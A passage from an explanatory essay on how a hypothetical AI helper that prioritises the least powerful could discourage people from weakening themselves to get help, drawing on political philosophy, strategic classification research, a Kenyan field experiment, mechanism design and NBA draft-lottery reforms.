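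Anderson argues that if people get help only when they aren't responsible for their situation, they have an incentive to deny responsibility and present themselves as helpless. A rule meant to stop people from weakening themselves on purpose would therefore encourage them to hide that they had done so. Ana would no longer gain by openly smashing her tools, but she might gain by staging an accident. In a class discussion recorded in Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2017), a student asked whether Anderson's own theory would similarly encourage people to complain of oppression. It could, since any condition for receiving help gives people a reason to appear to meet it. But under Anderson's theory, people who lack one of the guaranteed goods don't have to prove that it wasn't their fault.

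### A saboteur, a nun and a reckless driver

The theories give different answers for three people who have each lost most of their options: Ana, who destroyed hers to get help; a nun who gave away her property and promised never to own any again; and the uninsured driver, who is now blind.

| Approach | Ana | The nun | The driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heitzig and Potham's formula | Priority | Priority if the helper predicts she would never use money again | Priority |
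| Cohen | No claim | No claim | No claim if the risk was freely chosen |
| Van Parijs | Same payment as everyone else | Same payment as everyone else | Same payment as everyone else |
| Anderson | Guaranteed goods only | Guaranteed goods only | Guaranteed goods, including medical care |

The case against giving priority is strongest for Ana. She took a loss so that others would bear it, which is more clearly exploitative than shopping at Fortnum's. Refusing to make up her loss would also remove her reason for causing it. Anderson's guarantee would still protect her from destitution. Someone close to the guaranteed level might be tempted to destroy a little, but nobody could use the guarantee to get a larger share of everything else. Van Parijs's payment would give Ana no reason to destroy anything, but Anderson objects that paying everyone the same leaves less for people with greater needs.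 She says an income low enough to keep people working might satisfy a surfer who camps on the beach, but not a disabled person with special expenses.

The nun did not give up her property to attract help, so refusing to help her would deter nothing, and it might not harm her either. Cohen says that someone who gives up welfare out of devotion to an ideal that requires self-denial has no claim to compensation. Her case is less clear if she grew up in a strict religious community and never really chose the ideal. Anderson reports that Arneson would, under certain conditions, have the state subsidize very expensive religious ceremonies that people feel bound to perform.

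The nun is an awkward case for a measure based on all possible goals. If a helper predicts that she would never use money, whatever she wanted, it will rate her as very weak but conclude that money can't help her. A leximin helper would then give the money to the next weakest person. Weighting goals by what she wants would work better. If she cares only about prayer and service and can do both, her measured power is close to zero bits, the highest possible value on that scale. But the same weighting would give priority to someone who wanted only old claret.

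The driver was careless but had nothing to gain from the crash. Denying careless drivers medical care would probably deter few of them, since anyone who ignores the risk of going blind is unlikely to be thinking about who will pay for treatment. It would also punish some people for poor judgment they could not help. Arneson argues that foresight and self-control depend partly on genes and upbringing, so he would allow society to protect imprudent people from some of their own choices, for example by making them pay into a pension.

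Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to do something similar, even without a principle about responsibility. It would weigh the power a dangerous option gives people now against the power they might later lose by using it, and would offer the option only if it thought they would most probably not hurt themselves. The driver might then have no car. This could save the driver's sight, but it would take options away from people the AI had misjudged, before they had done anything reckless.

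## Measures of power that are harder to manipulate

A designer who would rather not judge people's motives can change the measure instead, so that Ana can't easily lower it or gains little when it falls. Each way of doing this misjudges a different group of people. (Worked examples without a named source use illustrative numbers.)

### Options and their use

The economist Amartya Sen compared a person who is fasting with one who is starving. They eat equally little, but only the person who is fasting could eat more. Sen's capability approach, which Heitzig and Potham drew on for their measure, therefore looks at what people are able to do as well as what they actually do.

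A measure of power based on what people spend is very easy to lower. Suppose Ana and Ben each have 10 units, and a levelling helper with 10 more to give judges them by their spending. If Ben spends all 10 and Ana spends only 4, she gains as much as if she had hidden the other 6, but without lying. A helper that counted what each of them could spend would give them equal help.

Counting options removes the reward for holding back in this way, but not the reward for destroying options or never building them. It also requires the helper to know what people could do but don't. The helper can't learn this from Ana's record, as her refusal to take trains showed. If it instead assumes that she can do what most people can, it wrongs anyone whose obstacles are hidden. A woman with a car and a licence may have a husband who forbids her to drive. Someone with an eating disorder may look like Sen's fasting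 person but be much closer to the starving one.

The helper could also pay people to use an option and see whether they do. If someone who never sends text messages sends a hundred when paid for each one, they were able to send them all along. But Ana will reveal an ability this way only if the payment is worth more to her than the help she would lose.

### Best demonstrated performance

People can understate their ability more easily than they can overstate it. Anyone can miss a putt on purpose, but a poor golfer can't hole one just by wanting to. A person's best results are therefore better evidence of ability than their average results, as long as luck plays a small part.

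In golf, weaker players get a handicap, which is a number of strokes to subtract from their score, so players have a reason to look worse than they are. The World Handicap System, introduced in 2020, is designed to make this harder. It averages the best 8 of a player's last 20 scores, adjusted for the difficulty of the course. If the result is more than 3 strokes above the player's lowest handicap of the past year, the system counts only half of the increase beyond 3 and caps the total increase at 5. If a player beats their handicap by 7 strokes or more in a single round, the system lowers their handicap.

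Suppose a golfer's last 20 adjusted scores include each whole number from 10 to 19 twice. Her average is 14.5, and her best eight average 11.5. If she instead deliberately scores 25 in every second round, and her honest rounds include each number from 10 to 19 once, her overall average rises by 5.25 strokes but her best-eight average rises by only 2.

The rule works less well against a player who deliberately plays worse only on her good days. If she never lets herself score better than 13, she adds just 12 strokes over 20 rounds, which raises her overall average by 0.6 but her best-eight average by 1.5. An AI helper that looked only at Ana's best work would have the same weakness, since she could do most things normally and hold back whenever she was about to do unusually well.

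This protection disadvantages people whose ability has really declined. Suppose a golfer who always scored 10 hurts her back and now always scores 18. Her handicap stays at 10 for 12 rounds, because eight of her last 20 scores still date from before the injury. After 20 rounds, the best-eight rule alone would give her 18, but the limits hold her at 15. If she plays once a week, the limits don't begin to loosen until more than a year after the injury. A handicap committee can override them, but then someone has to judge whether she is really injured.

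A golf handicap is based on the best eight of a player's last 20 scores. If a golfer gets steadily worse, her best eight scores are always the oldest eight, so her handicap reflects what she could do about 15 rounds ago. An AI system that used this rule for a person with dementia would always overestimate what they can do.

It would also overestimate the power of people whose condition varies. Suppose someone who is ill can bring about any of 16 outcomes on 8 days out of 20 and none on the others, and they can't choose which day they will need to act. Judged by those 8 days alone, they would seem to have 4 bits of power. With a 0.4 chance of attaining each outcome and ζ = 2, Heitzig and Potham's formula gives log₂(16 × 0.4²), or about 1.4 bits.

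### Frozen baselines

A helper could measure everyone once and ignore later changes. If Ana and Ben each have 10 units on the measuring day, each gets 5 units of help whatever happens next. Ana gains nothing by hiding or destroying resources after that day, and she keeps everything she builds. She can still hide resources beforehand if she knows the date.

A frozen baseline makes no distinction between sabotage and misfortune, so if a fire destroys 6 of Ana's units, she ends up 3 units worse off than she would under levelling. Children born after the measuring day have no baseline. People who were weak that day and later recovered keep getting help they no longer need.

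Updating the baseline corrects these errors but restores some of the incentive. Suppose Ana and Ben have 4 units each, and the helper distributes 10 units between them every year. Ana can make an investment that brings her 6 more units a year for ten years, but the effort is as bad for her as losing 40 units. If the helper levels every year, she keeps 3 of the 6 units, 30 in all, so she doesn't invest. With a permanent baseline, she would keep all 60 and invest. If the helper updates the baseline after *L* years and then levels, she keeps 6L + 3(10 − L) units, so she gains from investing only if *L* is more than 3⅓ years.

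A four-year delay would therefore be enough to make the investment worthwhile. But someone who lost 6 units in the fire would also have to wait four years, missing out on 3 units of help each year. A longer delay preserves more of the incentive to build but makes the victim wait longer.

People also have to believe that the baseline is fixed. In 1996 the United States began basing some farm payments on the area farmers had planted in the past, regardless of what they planted afterwards. In 2002 Congress let farmers update that area, which gave them a reason to keep planting in case Congress allowed another update.

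Heitzig and Potham also mention using a baseline as a constraint, where an AI system could pursue some other objective provided that long-term aggregate power never falls below its starting value. They warn that this constraint may be impossible to satisfy. It could also reward sabotage, since an AI system bound by it might have to make up for whatever Ana destroyed.

### Comparing people in like circumstances

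In a 1993 paper, John Roemer proposed comparing people with others in similar circumstances. Society first lists the circumstances it doesn't hold people responsible for, such as their parents' education, and then groups people who share the same circumstances into types. A person's rank within their type is used to measure how responsibly they have acted. In Roemer's best-known example, a steelworker who has smoked for 30 years and a professor who has smoked for 8 are equally responsible if each has smoked for the median number of years for their type. In Roemer's view, policy should then make outcomes as equal as possible for people at the same rank in different types.

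Suppose five people went to good schools and have 8, 9, 10, 12 and 16 units, and five went to bad schools and have 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. Ana, who has 10, hides 6 of her units. The helper now sees these levels:

| Place within the type | Good schools | Bad schools |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 4 (Ana) | 2 |
| Second | 8 | 4 |
| Middle | 9 | 5 |
| Fourth | 12 | 6 |
| Highest | 16 | 8 |

If the helper has 10 units and levels all ten people together, it brings the lowest five up to 6.2. Ana gets 2.2 units, although she would have got nothing if she had been honest. Under Roemer's approach, the helper might set aside 2 units for each place and level the two people who share it. All the help then goes to people from bad schools, so Ana gets nothing for hiding her units and would get nothing for destroying them.

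This works because Ana acts alone. If everyone from the good schools showed only a quarter of what they had, the helper would see 2, 2.25, 2.5, 3 and 4. Their type would then look worse off than the other type at every rank except the lowest, where the two would tie. The procedure treats differences between types as nobody's fault, so it would send them most of the help.

It is also unfair to anyone whose disadvantage isn't on the list. If Ana has only 4 units because of an undiagnosed illness, she still gets nothing, while someone from a bad school who has 8 gets 2 more. Adding health to the list would help her, but as the list grows, the types soon become too small. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 types, and twenty produce more than a million. If Ana is the only person in her type, there is nobody to compare her with, so all her weakness counts as bad luck and she again has an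 incentive to weaken herself.

### Compensation and neutrality

Even a helper that could observe circumstances and effort perfectly would face a conflict between two principles, which the economists Marc Fleurbaey and Walter Bossert analysed in the 1990s. Full compensation requires people who make the same effort to end up equal, whatever their circumstances, while neutrality requires people in the same circumstances to get the same transfer, whatever their effort.

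Suppose a person's power is their circumstances multiplied by their effort, where circumstances are 1 or 3 and effort is 1 or 2. Full compensation requires a person in bad circumstances to receive 2 units more than a person in good circumstances when both have effort 1, and 4 units more when both have effort 2. Neutrality requires that difference to be the same at both levels of effort, so no set of transfers satisfies both principles.

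| Circumstances and effort | Power without help | With full compensation | With one neutral scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, low effort | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Bad, high effort | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Good, low effort | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Good, high effort | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The neutral scheme gives 1 unit to each person in bad circumstances and takes 1 from each person in good ones. These transfers ignore effort, so everyone keeps all the power they gain by trying harder, and nobody has a new reason to hold back. Someone in bad circumstances who makes a high effort still ends with 3 units, while someone in good circumstances who makes the same effort ends with 5. Full compensation closes that gap, but a person in good circumstances then keeps only 2 of the 3 units they gain by trying harder.

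A designer whose main concern is self-disempowerment therefore has reason to prefer neutrality, even though it disadvantages people who work hard in bad circumstances. The conflict would disappear if circumstances added a fixed amount to each person's power, regardless of effort. That seems unlikely for something like schooling, which usually makes later effort more productive.

### Rules that anticipate manipulation

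A helper can also keep using a measure that people can change, but allow for the changes in advance. Computer scientists call this strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (2015), by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, describes a game in which a jury publishes a rule for sorting people, and a contestant then spends money or effort to change what the jury sees. The jury wants a rule that still sorts people correctly after those changes.

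Suppose the helper is meant to help everyone with fewer than 5 units. Help is worth 8 to whoever gets it, and people lose 4 for each unit they hide, so they will hide up to 2 units to get it. If the helper publishes a cutoff of 5, everyone with fewer than 7 units can qualify. If it publishes a cutoff of 3, only people with fewer than 5 can, as intended.

However, Ben, who has 4 units, now has to hide more than one of them to get the help meant for him. If he can't or won't, he gets no help, while someone with 6.5 units who can hide each one for 2 still gets it. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) summarises earlier research that found both problems in general: robust rules force qualified people into burdensome manipulation, and unequal ability to manipulate leads to unfair outcomes.

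These rules can also be hard to find. *Strategic Classification* proves that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard when the costs of manipulation can take any form, so no fast method works in every case unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that no fast method can always find even a locally optimal rule, one that no small change would improve, unless the complexity classes P and PLS are equal. These are worst-case results, and simpler kinds of cost allow fast methods.

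### Why a helper should underuse what it sees

In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik show that a designer who can commit to a rule should put less weight on manipulable data than the data would seem to justify afterwards.

A simple version of the problem shows why. Let people's true need vary with a variance of 1. The helper estimates need by multiplying reported need by a weight *b* and correcting for the average exaggeration. People exaggerate in proportion to *b*, because a larger weight makes exaggeration more rewarding, but some do it more easily than others. If this difference in ease also has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to need, the helper's average squared error is

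(1 − b)² + b⁴.

The first term is the information the helper throws away, and the second is the noise from unequal exaggeration. (If everyone exaggerated equally, the helper could subtract it and lose no accuracy.)

| Weight on reported need | Error if nobody exaggerates | Error if people respond |
|---|---|---|
| 1, trusting every report | 0 | 1 |
| 0.68, without commitment | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 0.59, with commitment | 0.17 | 0.29 |
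| 0, ignoring every report | 1 | 1 |

Trusting every report is as bad as ignoring them all. Giving the reports a weight of 0.59 minimises the helper's error, but once people have reported, the helper could reduce its error from 0.29 to 0.26 by raising the weight to 0.74. If people expect it to keep adjusting the weight, they exaggerate more, and the weight settles at 0.68.

Heitzig and Potham prove that, in a simple case with one person, their AI would commit itself to a policy if it could, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. But it would commit to the policy it would have followed anyway, and resisting manipulation requires committing to a different one.

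Underweighting works by giving people less help for each unit of apparent need. It has no effect when a single indivisible gift goes to whoever scores lowest, because shrinking every score by the same proportion leaves the same person at the bottom. A strict worst-off-first AI would instead have to shift weight from signals that are easy to change to harder ones.

### A field experiment in Kenya

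Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested that kind of shift on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, using an app that recorded how people used their phones, much as some Kenyan lenders do to decide who gets a loan. In the first part of the study, participants either had no incentive to change their behaviour or earned money for changing one behaviour, such as making more calls. The team used their responses to estimate how hard each behaviour was to change.

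Texts were much easier to change than calls, and simple totals were easier to change than measures of how much someone's behaviour varied. People at the 90th percentile of ability to manipulate these measures found it twice as easy as those at the 10th.

The team then offered participants up to 1,000 shillings, about 10 dollars, if the app guessed that they had a certain characteristic, such as a high income. For some, the app used a rule from LASSO, a standard statistical method that assumes behaviour will stay the same. For others, it used a robust rule that allowed for how the team expected people to respond. To predict income, the LASSO rule deducted 0.4 cents for every text sent. The robust rule deducted 0.1 cents, dropped incoming texts and added a small deduction for evening texts, which were harder to change. It kept most of the weight on outgoing calls.

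The table shows the typical error across all the characteristics, meaning the gap between what a rule paid and what it should have paid.

| What participants knew | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No incentive to change behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| The reward but not the rule | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| The reward and the rule | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23 percent. Switching to the robust rule and disclosing it raised the error by only 9.3 percent compared with the undisclosed standard rule. With disclosure, the robust rule's 51-cent advantage across all the characteristics was statistically significant, but its 19-cent advantage for income alone could have been due to chance.

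The experiment is good evidence that a designer can estimate how people will respond and use those estimates to make better decisions. It is weaker evidence about self-disempowerment, because people earned money for seeming rich or intelligent rather than weak. They also responded less to deductions than to rewards. Phone use explained less than 3 percent of the differences in income, so neither rule identified poor people well. The payments were small compared with what a powerful AI helper might offer.

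Many companies keep their rules secret and retrain them when people start to manipulate them. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case chosen to show how badly this can go. A standard rule had a squared error of 0.25 on honest data and about 4,200 once people responded to it. Retraining made the error swing between about 1,500 and 4,200, because each new rule fitted only the behaviour that the last one had produced. The robust rule's error was about 7 with or without manipulation.

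A designer who cannot run an experiment first might use people's guesses instead. For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight also asked 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond to payments. The guesses correlated only weakly with the measured costs of manipulation. According to the paper's 2026 online appendix, they would still have reduced the predicted error for a disclosed income rule from 3.88 to 3.64 dollars, compared with 3.59 using measured costs, but they would not have helped with predicting intelligence.

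### When to drop a signal altogether

The simplest defence is to remove from the measure whatever people can manipulate. Medicare Advantage, an American programme, pays private insurers more for sicker patients. Insurers therefore gain when their patients look weak, as a person would under a worst-off-first AI, and they record more or graver diagnoses than they otherwise would. Partly for this reason, the government removed conditions including angina and a form of malnutrition from the payment formula in 2024. As a result, insurers no longer receive extra payment for those conditions even when patients really have them.

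Kaur, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Feature Selection*, find that manipulability alone is usually a poor reason to drop a signal. A signal may be worth keeping if it predicts need well and the other signals are about as easy to manipulate, because the designer can then shrink all their weights together. Dropping it makes more sense when a harder-to-manipulate signal carries much of the same information. In tests on healthcare data with simulated manipulation, their method for choosing both which signals to keep and how much to shrink their weights made the formula more robust while keeping much of its accuracy.

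However, Heitzig and Potham's formula is already biased toward irreversible loss, and relying on signals that are hard to change would strengthen that bias under a worst-off-first AI.

### When people change the real thing

Many researchers recommend using only signals that cause the outcome being predicted. If a bank looks at income and income helps people repay loans, an applicant who raises their income to get a loan also becomes a safer borrower. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, prove that such a rule can be free of errors after people have adapted to it, if everyone can change enough and hidden factors leave only a limited range of cases unclear. The rule is too demanding at first, so people in the unclear range improve until they are clearly qualified. Outside those conditions, the bank can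 lose useful information by ignoring the other signals.

Under a worst-off-first AI, the same reasoning works against the people being measured. Tools, training and health are causes of power, so if the measure depends only on them, Ana can't lower it by hiding her power and would have to destroy some of it. The helper's errors could then disappear because everyone who wanted to seem weak had made themselves weak. The loss of power will deter Ana if the help is divisible, but it may not if she can win a large indivisible gift.

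Measuring power by signals that don't cause it doesn't necessarily stop people from weakening themselves. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) distinguish gaming, which changes only the prediction, from improvement, which also changes the quality being predicted. They give an example in which a rule that uses only a side effect of that quality still leads people to improve, because the easiest way to change the side effect is to change its cause. People can become weaker for the same reason. If a helper judges poverty by how empty people's fridges are, the easiest way to look poor may be to buy less food.

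A designer therefore needs to know what causes what, and which changes people find easiest to make. Miller and colleagues prove that finding rules that encourage improvement is at least as hard as discovering the causal links between the variables. For many sources of power, such as friendships or confidence, nobody knows those links well.

It is also hard to tell how much any one party is manipulating. *Who's Gaming the System?* (2024) shows that data can rank parties by how much they manipulate, but can't reveal exactly how much each does, and even the ranking requires strong assumptions. One is that any difference in behaviour between otherwise comparable parties is due to manipulation. Someone in unusual circumstances could then look like a cheat, and the paper warns that some people are less able than others to answer such an accusation.

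### The price in accuracy

In Kenya, the robust rule's error was 8 cents (about 2 percent) higher than the standard rule's when nobody had a reason to manipulate, and 51 cents (11 percent) lower when people knew the rule. Judged by squared error, the robust rule is the better choice if the chance that people will know the rule and respond to it is more than about one in nine. Most designers of a worst-off-first AI should expect a higher chance than that, since the AI would give people a lasting reason to learn how it works.

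The loss of accuracy was greater in the simple version of Frankel and Kartik's problem. The best rule had an error of 0.17 even when everyone was honest, and 0.29 when people changed their behavior in response to the rule. The Kenyan figure was low partly because phone use revealed so little about people that there was little accuracy to lose.

These averages don't show that the extra error is largest for people whose need is furthest from average, including those in greatest need. With a weight of 0.59, a helper estimates a need 2 units above average as only 1.18 units above, while its estimate for a person of average need stays the same.

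Shifting weight between signals can also change who comes first. Suppose a helper adds two scores for need, one from people's records and one from their own reports of pain. Ben scores 1 and 5, and Carl scores 3 and 2, so Ben comes first by 6 to 5. Since pain is easy to exaggerate, a robust helper might halve the weight on the pain score. Carl then comes first by 4 to 3.5. If both men told the truth, Ben loses his place because other people might have lied, and he has no better evidence to offer.

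## Rules for giving help that weaken the incentive

A designer can also leave the measure of power alone and change how much help a low score brings. The most direct way is to look for a strategyproof rule, under which nobody can gain by misreporting. (Examples without a named source again use illustrative numbers.)

### Levelling everyone down

When resources are divisible, a strategyproof rule can reach the maximin value. Liu, Liu and Tang (2015), in *Mechanism design for resource allocation*, study people who each bring a private amount of a resource to a common pool, which a central rule then divides. They prove that any method that finds the highest achievable minimum becomes strategyproof if it then lowers everyone to that minimum.

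This works because everyone's result then equals the minimum. If Ana declares less than she has, the pool shrinks, so the highest achievable minimum can't rise, and neither can her result. The same is true of any group that underreports together.

The proof assumes that a larger pool never rules out an outcome, that the rule can make one person worse off without affecting anyone else, and that whatever Ana holds back is useless to her, so holding it back is no better than destroying it. The result therefore applies if Ana burns 6 units, but not if she hides them and takes them back later.

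The rule wastes everything people could have above the minimum. Suppose 999 people could reach 20 units, but one person has an illness that keeps them at 2 whatever anyone does. The rule would leave all 1,000 people at 2. Maximin permits this, but leximin forbids it. A helper that can only add to what people have couldn't carry out the rule anyway.

A variant in the same paper equalizes people's gains over what they would have without the rule, as long as that starting point is public information. If a helper equalizes gains using a fixed stock of help, everyone gets the same amount, so low power no longer brings extra help.

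Computer networks already use a strategyproof rule called max-min fairness, but it also evens out what people receive, not what they end up with. *Online Learning Demands in Max-min Fairness* (Kandasamy, Sela and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with four users who have equal claims to a machine and want 10, 28, 40 and 50 percent of it. The rule gives the first two what they want and the others 31 percent each. Users have no reason to exaggerate, since capacity beyond their needs is worth nothing to them. If everyone can always use more power, as Ana can, the rule gives equal shares.

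*Optimal Nash Equilibria for Bandwidth Allocation* (Plaut, 2019) gives no reason to expect a soft minimum to be harder to cheat than maximin, though it studies network capacity rather than power, so the comparison is only an analogy. The paper considers a family of welfare measures that runs from the simple total to the minimum. The soft minimum belongs to this family if power is the logarithm of a number of outcomes, because each person's term is then that number raised to the exponent −ξ. Plaut proves that, for sharing network capacity, only the minimum always allows a rule under which honesty is everyone's best strategy. The softer measures can meet a weaker standard. If users bid for capacity with equal budgets of artificial money, Plaut's bidding rules lead to the best result whenever each user is responding as well as possible to the others.

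### Truthful rules for indivisible goods

Truthful rules do much worse when goods can't be divided. Mu'alem and Schapira (2018) prove in *Setting Lower Bounds on Truthfulness* that no truthful deterministic rule can guarantee any positive fraction of the maximin value, even when there are only two people and two goods and the rule can charge for the goods.

Suppose a rule guarantees each person at least a tenth of the maximin value. Ana values an operation at 2 and a training course at 0.1, while Ben values them at 4 and 1.1. The rule must give Ana the operation and Ben the course, which makes the lowest value 1.1. Swapping them would leave Ana with 0.1, less than a tenth of 1.1. Now suppose Ben values the operation at only 0.1 and the course at 0.009. The rule must then give Ben the operation and Ana the course, which leaves each of them with 0.1, because the course would leave Ben with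 less than a tenth of that.

So a Ben who values the operation at 4 can get it by claiming that almost nothing would benefit him. To deter him, the rule would have to charge at least 2.9 more for the operation than for the course. But a Ben who really had the low values would not pay that for something worth only 0.091 more to him, so he would claim to have the high ones. There is no charge that would make both of them honest, and the same conflict arises for any other fraction.

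Random choice helps, at least when the goal is weaker. A person's maximin share is the most they could secure by dividing the goods into as many bundles as there are people and taking the bundle they value least. If Ana and Ben share four goods that Ana values at 3, 1, 1 and 1, her share is 3. *On the Limitations of Truthful Maximin Share Approximation* (Babaioff and Frosh, 2026) studies rules that may use chance but not payments, and under which honesty gives each person the best average result. For two people, the most such a rule can guarantee each of them is two thirds of their share. No such rule can guarantee more than 6/7 for three people or 9/10 for larger groups, and the best guarantee anyone has found for groups of every size is 1/6.

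If everyone were honest, two people could always get their full shares, and the achievable fraction would approach 1 in very large groups. The gap therefore results from requiring truthfulness. However, the theorem does not rule out rules that are nearly truthful. In a group of 1,000, it shows only that a rule guaranteeing full shares must sometimes let someone gain at least about 0.01 percent by lying.

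These limits for indivisible goods concern false reports about what people value. If Ana has really destroyed her options, she can describe her position truthfully and still get the help. Even the guarantee of two thirds of a maximin share is based on each person's own valuation of the goods, and it doesn't put the weakest person first.

### Audits

If a rule can't make people honest by itself, the helper can check what they say. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) works out how to do this with the fewest resources when several people want one indivisible good, payments are impossible and a check always reveals the truth.

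Suppose the good should go to whoever needs it more. Ana's and Ben's needs are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and each check uses resources worth 0.8 on the same scale. The best rule is to make one of them, say Ben, the default recipient. If Ana reports a need below 4, Ben gets the good without a check. If she reports 4 or more, the helper checks whoever reports the greater need and gives that person the good if the report is true. Neither can gain by exaggerating, because any exaggeration that would win the good leads to a check.

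This rule meets an average need of 6.08 after a deduction for checks, compared with 5.87 for checking the neediest claimant every time and 5 for always giving the good to Ben. The rule is arbitrary when both needs are low, though. Ben gets the good even if his need is 1 and Ana's is 3. When the helper knows of no difference between people in advance, a coin toss can pick the default recipient.

Audits for divisible help need a penalty. In an earlier example, Ana ended with 15 units if she was honest and 18 if she hid 6. If an audit only corrects the record, she still ends with 15 when she is caught, so she loses nothing by trying. If the helper instead denies her all help, she ends with 10, and hiding leaves her worse off on average once the chance of an audit exceeds 3/8. But the penalty leaves Ana at 10 and Ben at 20, and a maximin helper would rather equalize them. This is the timing problem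 again, so the designer has to make the penalty binding beforehand.

Audits, like better measurement, don't deter real destruction, and they might encourage it. If the help is an indivisible gift of 8 units and an audit prevents Ana from hiding what she has, her best remaining option is to destroy 2 units to win the gift.

### Ordeals and help in kind

A helper can also make help unattractive to people who don't need it. In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) argue that an ordeal, such as a tedious application, can be worthwhile if it discourages pretenders more than people in need. Suppose help is worth 8 units to someone in need and 3 to a pretender, and the effort of applying is equivalent to losing 4. The pretender won't apply, and the person in need still will, but the effort offsets half the benefit. If an illness doubles the effort,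 that person gains nothing by applying.

Two field studies found opposite effects on targeting. *Self-Targeting* (Alatas and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in 400 Indonesian villages. In some villages, households had to apply in person for a cash programme, while in others officials assessed them without an application. Both groups faced the same test of what they owned. The households that received money were substantially poorer where people had to apply, largely because better-off households expected to fail the test and didn't bother applying. Making the application slightly harder did not improve targeting further.

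In *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019), Deshpande and Li study closures of American Social Security offices, which help people apply for disability benefits. After a closure, the number of recipients in the surrounding area fell by 16 percent, but applications fell by only 10 percent. The closures therefore kept many people who would have qualified from getting benefits. The effects were largest for people with moderately severe conditions and those with little education. Crowding at the remaining offices seems to have mattered more than longer journeys.

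The Indonesian households faced a modest trip and could guess their chances of success. The American applicants lost help with a difficult process, and those who most needed that help often had a good claim. An ordeal therefore works best when it is small and a reliable test follows it. Even then, it won't deter Ana if she has destroyed enough to be sure of passing the test. Paperwork may also stop working as an ordeal for anyone whose AI assistant fills in the forms. An unpleasant test of need is also open to Wolff's objection about humiliation.

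Help in kind avoids some of these burdens, and Nichols and Zeckhauser discuss it for the same reason. Someone who hides a car gains little from a bus pass, and the helper doesn't have to make anyone queue.

A stricter version, in which the helper replaces only what a person lost, would also deter destruction. If Ana destroys 2 units, she gets at most 2 back, so she can't use the loss to get a gift of 8. But someone who never had any options has lost nothing and would get nothing, so this rule would protect existing advantages instead of helping the weakest.

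### Sports drafts that reward losing

Professional sports leagues have long tried to help their weakest teams without encouraging teams to be weak. In a draft, teams take turns choosing players who are entering the league, and the weaker teams usually choose early. A team with little hope of a title can therefore gain by losing on purpose, which fans call tanking. This closely resembles the incentive under a worst-off-first AI, except that a team's owners gain the future players while its fans and current players suffer the defeats.

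The National Basketball Association has changed its draft rules often enough to show how teams respond. In 1985 it stopped giving the first pick to one of the worst teams and instead held a lottery in which all teams that had missed the playoffs had equal chances. In 1990 it gave the worst teams better chances again. Taylor and Trogdon compared three seasons around these changes in *Losing to win* (2002) and found strong evidence that teams were more likely to lose when losing brought a reward.

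For the 2019 draft, the NBA cut the worst team's chance of the first pick from 25 to 14 percent and gave the second- and third-worst teams the same chance. *On the Incentive Structure of Tournaments* (Schmidt, 2024) used data on individual events in games and found signs that teams competing for the best lottery odds held back in the season before this change but not in the season after it. The study compares only two seasons, and the improvement did not last. In 2025–26, five teams won fewer than 18 percent of their games after the mid-season break, more teams than in any previous season.

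The league also tried punishment, fining the Utah Jazz $500,000 for keeping two leading players out of the final quarter of two games, one of which Utah won anyway. According to Flashscore's *NBA approve 'anti-tanking' changes to draft system* (2026), the league's commissioner warned that fines weren't working. Resting a good player can be sensible, so officials have trouble judging why a team did it, just as a helper has trouble judging why someone is weak.

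In May 2026 NBA team owners approved a new draft lottery by 29 votes to 1, the Associated Press reported in *NBA's board of governors passes anti-tanking changes to draft lottery process*. It applies to the 2027 through 2029 drafts. In each of the league's two conferences, the top six teams go straight to the playoffs, and the teams in seventh to tenth place compete for two more places in a short play-in tournament.

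| Final position | Number of teams | Lottery balls each | Chance of first pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three worst records | 3 | 2 | 5.4% |
| Other teams that miss the play-in | 7 | 3 | 8.1% |
| Ninth and tenth in each conference | 4 | 2 | 5.4% |
| Losers of the games between seventh and eighth | 2 | 1 | 2.7% |

A team near the bottom now has a reason to win and get out of the last three places. For the next seven teams, one more loss doesn't change the chance of the first pick unless it moves the team into a different row. The incentive to lose remains at the boundary above them, where a team that slips from tenth to eleventh in its conference raises its chance by half. Ziller (2026), in *Watching for drop-outs*, expects tanking to move there, to teams that could reach the play-in but prefer to fall out of the race, and asks how anyone will tell when they do.

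The drawback is that the weakest teams get less help. Each of the three worst teams had a 14 percent chance of the first pick under the old rules and now has a 5.4 percent chance, which is lower than that of seven stronger teams. They are still guaranteed a pick no later than twelfth. A worst-off-first AI that followed the same rule would no longer put the worst-off first.

### Stopping the count before losing pays

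No adjustment of the odds can solve the problem completely. Banchio and Munro (2021), in *Targeting in Tournaments with Dynamic Incentives*, study institutions that direct help to members who perform badly, including colleges that give financial aid. They prove that no rule based on cumulative performance can target help without rewarding poor performance. In a sports draft, for example, a team that can no longer reach the playoffs gains nothing in the standings from another win, so if its final record affects its pick at all, it does better to lose.

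Their solution is to stop counting at a moment that depends on results so far, while members still have enough to gain from doing well. Suppose a playoff place is worth 10 to a team, and one more counted defeat improves its draft position by 0.5. The team will try to win as long as a win raises its chance of the playoffs by more than 5 percentage points. A rule that stops counting its results before that effect gets too small still learns which teams are weak, but never rewards a deliberate defeat. (This simplifies their mechanism.)

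The argument depends on how much teams want to win now. According to a 2026 article in Scientific American, NBA officials fear that if the cutoff were earlier, teams that want draft picks badly enough would deliberately lose from the first day. Similarly, a helper could judge Ana by how she performed while competing for a job she wanted, but not if she cared more about the help than the job.

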